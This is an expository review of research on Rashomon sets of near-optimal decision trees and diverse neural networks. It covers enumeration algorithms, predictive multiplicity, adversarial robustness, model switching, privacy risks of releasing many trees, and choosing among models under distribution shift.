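*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces SORTD, a program that finds the best tree, then the second best, and so on. For each group of examples, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees and extends the list only when it needs the next one. If the left subtrees score 10 and 40 and the right ones 10 and 32, where lower is better, the best combination scores 20 and the next scores 42. A user can stop after 1,000 trees and know that no better tree is missing. To save time on trees of depth two, SORTD calculates their errors from counts of how often each pair of features occurs together. It was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

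PRAXIS, the program by Heile and colleagues, is faster but doesn't guarantee a complete list. For each group, it uses the objective value of a tree found by a quick method instead of calculating the true minimum. If the quick method finds subtrees with values of 125 and 85, PRAXIS discards the question, even if better subtrees with values of 120 and 80 exist. It can therefore miss trees, but every tree it returns is within the limit.

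On a dataset with 5,000 examples and 472 features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and 0.3 gigabytes of memory, SORTD took 34 hours and 22 gigabytes, and TreeFARMS did not finish. On the 22 datasets where Heile and colleagues could compare PRAXIS with a complete list, it found at least 98.4% of the trees on average, and usually all of them. The missing trees may not be typical, because PRAXIS misses trees exactly where the quick method does badly, so a complete list is safer for finding one unusual tree.

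### What a smaller sample misses

A complete list also shows how much a sample leaves out. On four large datasets, Heile and colleagues repeatedly ran the quick method on resampled data for as long as PRAXIS had run. These runs found either none or a small fraction of the near-optimal trees that PRAXIS found.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compares an approximate method with TreeFARMS, which lists every near-optimal tree, on three datasets. On all three, the approximation undercounted the inputs on which near-optimal models conflict. In one complete list of more than two million trees, the trees gave conflicting labels to about 52% of the inputs. Adding models to a list can raise this share but never lower it, so a sample tends to understate it. But a single odd tree can create a conflict, and the list counts every tree equally,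 even those a training program is unlikely to return.

### One flipped feature

Hsu and colleagues used such lists to study adversarial inputs. They first proved that a simpler kind of model, the rule list, is fragile on its own. A rule list is a tree in which each question either settles the label or leads to the next question. Take this one for loan applicants:

- If the applicant has a steady job, predict repayment.
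- Otherwise, if the applicant has missed a payment, predict default.
- Otherwise, predict repayment.

An adversary who can change one feature of each applicant can leave the list wrong about everyone who would otherwise get past the first rule. Changing the first feature makes the list predict repayment for any defaulter without a steady job. Changing the second makes it predict default for any repayer who would otherwise reach the last line.

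The theorem states that the error rate rises by at least

(n₊ − n̄₊)/n

Here n is the number of examples and n₊ is the number of positive ones, in this case defaulters. The number n̄₊ counts the positive examples that the list settles before it reaches the first rule that predicts a positive label. With 1,000 applicants, 400 defaulters and 50 defaulters with steady jobs, the error rate rises by at least 35 percentage points. (The main text of the paper prints n in place of n₊, but the proof supports only this weaker bound.)

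The proof assumes that each rule predicts the majority label among the examples it classifies. Defaulters who reach the last line were already misclassified, but at least as many repayers reach it, and the attack makes the model misclassify all of those repayers. If a rule can combine up to l features and the first positive prediction is in rule I, the adversary may need up to l + I − 1 changes. When each rule uses one feature, a single change is always enough.

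Hsu and colleagues then listed near-optimal trees of depth four or less for three real datasets, on re-arrest, credit default and loan risk. They attacked each tree separately by flipping one yes-or-no feature of each example. Accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for every tree except one credit-default tree, on which the attack had no effect.

Flipping one feature is the smallest change such data allow, but it can represent a large change in a person's circumstances. If a feature records whether someone has more than three earlier arrests, flipping it could mean changing the count from three to four or from none to four. The correct label might change too, but Hsu and colleagues still count only the original label as correct. A fall of 60 points here is therefore not comparable with the same fall under an invisible change to a photograph.

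The exceptional tree is a good reason to make complete lists. It is near-optimal and withstands this attack, but a small random sample of the list would very probably have missed it.

*The Rashomon Set Has It All*, a separate 2026 study by Hsu, Cao, Semenova and Zhong, examines whether searching the near-optimal set is enough to find trees that are robust, fair or stable, without a special training method for each aim. It reports that the set contained individual trees that performed as well as trees optimised directly for these criteria. This is compatible with the attack results, because a tree can be as robust as the best specially trained tree and still be fragile. The study also judged each criterion separately, so the most robust tree need not be the fairest.

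### Switching to another tree

If an adversary has found altered inputs that one tree misclassifies, the tree's owner could switch to another near-optimal tree without retraining. This helps only if the two trees label some of those inputs differently, because their error rates on the inputs can differ by no more than the share they label differently.

For linear classifiers, Hsu and colleagues derive a more exact result. A Euclidean attack of length η on a classifier with weights ŵ lowers the score of another classifier w, in the direction of the correct label, by

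η ‖w‖ cos(w, ŵ)

If the weight vectors are at right angles, the attack has no effect on the second classifier. But a classifier that is unaffected by an attack aimed at another model isn't necessarily robust. In the two-point example, no attack aimed at (5, 0, 0), however large, changes the score of (0, 50, 0). Yet (0, 50, 0) has a margin of only 0.1, a tenth of the margin of (5, 0, 0).

The researchers tested switching on six datasets, where the lists averaged about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees. They attacked the best tree with changes of up to 0.1 per feature, then gave the altered inputs to every other tree. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary inputs tended to do better on the altered ones, with a rank correlation that was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four.

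On the other two datasets, some trees gave the same labels as the best tree on all the unaltered inputs used for the comparison, but still did well on the altered ones. Counting disagreements on the unaltered inputs could not have identified these trees.

Switching models helped less with images. Hsu and colleagues took ten networks that classify photographs of animals and attacked each in turn, with perturbations of at most 8/255 in the maximum norm. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 44.0% for the network under attack and to 61.7% for the other nine. Switching therefore regains 17.7 points, but the other networks still lose two thirds as much accuracy as the attacked one. The ten networks share most of their layers, which may explain why an attack on one often works on the others.

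### When the attacker knows the whole set

An attacker who knows every model could look for inputs that fool many of them at once. Hsu and colleagues tested this with up to ten trees, chosen to disagree as much as possible, on samples of 100 examples. They searched every combination of the trees' regions for a change to the input that would fool all the chosen trees. As they added trees, the attack became less effective against each one, because fewer changes worked on all of them.

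This is encouraging, but a real attacker needs less than the test requires. If the owner picks one of ten trees at random for each input, a change that fools seven of them succeeds 70% of the time. If the attacker knows which tree is in use, fooling that tree alone is enough, and one flip defeated nearly every tree in the earlier experiment. Switching therefore protects the owner only while the attacker can't tell which tree is active. With a simple search method, the search time also grows exponentially with the number of trees, but a faster method may exist.

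Combining the trees in a majority vote has a similar weakness. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of fooling each model. If the failures are independent, the paper's bound on the failure rate of a 21-model vote is 16%. If the failures have a correlation of 0.2, the corresponding bound is at least 51% however many models vote. An attacker who knows the models would also choose changes that make them fail together.

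### The privacy cost

Releasing several trees can reveal their training data. Each tree shows how many training examples satisfy certain combinations of features, and together the trees narrow down what the examples could have been. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 examples and used a program to guess the examples' features from up to 200 trees. The program's error fell as they released more trees, and it generally fell faster when the trees had more of the variety that makes switching useful.

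The researchers suggest limiting the number of trees released so that the reconstruction error stays within 35% of a baseline for the dataset. For the re-arrest data, this allows only two trees, although the gain in robustness doesn't level off until about seven. For a diabetes dataset, it allows 120, while the gain levels off at about 12. The 35% threshold is arbitrary, and data with thousands of examples may be harder to reconstruct. An owner can avoid much of the reconstruction risk by keeping the list of trees private, as the researchers recommend, which would also keep it from attackers.

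### Training networks to differ

A neural network has too many possible weights to list. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, instead train several networks together and penalise them for relying on the same features. For each training input, they minimise

average prediction loss + λ₁ · average of cos²(gᵢ, gⱼ) + λ₂ · average of ‖P(gᵢ) − gᵢ‖²

Here gᵢ is the input gradient of network i, the direction in which a change to the input raises the network's score fastest. The second term compares each pair of networks and is smallest when their gradients are at right angles. In the two-point example, it would favour the pair (5, 0, 0) and (0, 50, 0), which use different coordinates to fit the data.

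But it would also accept (5, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 500), whose gradients are almost at right angles even though both label every input from the training source identically. The third term prevents this. P keeps only the part of a gradient along directions in which natural inputs vary, and the term penalises networks for responding to changes in any other direction. The researchers learn these directions from unlabelled images, which ideally include the kinds of image they expect later.

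This restriction is sensible for distribution shift, but it removes many of the models relevant to adversarial inputs, because an adversary can use directions in which natural images never vary. Without the third term, Teney and colleagues found networks that each relied on one or a few pixels, which they compare to adversarial examples.

Their first experiment used collages of four small images, one each from MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In training, all four images indicated the correct label. In each of four tests, only one image indicated the correct label, and the other three were random. The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each test.

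| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 networks | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
| Second term only, 1,024 networks | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Both terms and fine-tuning, 8 networks | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained on the test's own source | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

All eight ordinary networks relied on the MNIST digit and, without it, did no better than guessing. Retraining the model eight times would not have revealed the other three cues.

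The experiment shows that other predictive cues exist, but not all of them lead to near-optimal classifiers. A network that uses only the CIFAR-10 image would be right about 67% of the time on held-out collages too, compared with almost 100% for one that uses the digit.

The second test used Camelyon17, the tissue images on which earlier models with similar clean accuracy had performed differently at a new hospital. Teney and colleagues kept the features of a trained network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. With ordinary training, accuracy at the test hospital was 68.4%, with a deviation of 0.1 points between seeds. When they trained 12 classifiers to differ from one another, the best reached 81.6% on average. The fixed features already contained information that ordinary training of the last layer never used. The gain depended heavily on the original network.

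In a third test, on yes-or-no questions about photographs, networks often gave the same answers while relying on different parts of the image. The best of 16 of these networks scored 71.5% on a set of unusual questions, compared with 67.3% for the best of 16 ordinary networks.

Finding a model this way proves that such an alternative exists. But the penalties push training towards solutions it might otherwise never reach, so the number of models found doesn't measure how often ordinary training would find them. The collages are an extreme case, since eight ordinary runs found no such models. A failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists, because another penalty or a longer search might find one.

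### Choosing among the models

The models were selected for having similar accuracy on the training source, so that accuracy can't be used to choose among them. On Camelyon17, it didn't predict which classifier would do best at the new hospitals. The 81.6% figure depends on using labelled test images to choose the classifier, and the best classifier for one new hospital was typically not the best for another.

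A few labelled examples from the new source can be enough to choose between models. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, and accuracy on these had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the whole set. Choosing from a very long list needs more caution, because a model can score well by luck. If a million trees were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, the best score on 100 examples would be about 90%. Trees from one list make related mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

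Theory is of little help without such examples. Hsu and colleagues prove that models within half the tolerance of the best remain near-optimal after a small shift in the inputs, as long as the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. But with a tolerance of two percentage points, the proof applies only if no group of inputs becomes more or less common by more than half a percentage point, and moving to a new hospital could easily cause a larger shift.

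If the owner is worried about adversarial inputs, they can attack or verify each candidate model. They first have to choose a norm and a perturbation limit, because which model is most robust may depend on both.

Domain knowledge can also decide between cues that predict the labels equally well. Teney and colleagues note that a bird classifier should rely on shape and ignore the background, while colour may matter more for traffic signs. If the birds in a dataset always appear in trees, the data cannot show which cue to prefer. Researchers can sometimes build an expert's requirement into the search. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) lists only decision trees in which high-risk leaves come before lower-risk ones along each path, so that a doctor can identify the most urgent patients after a few questions.
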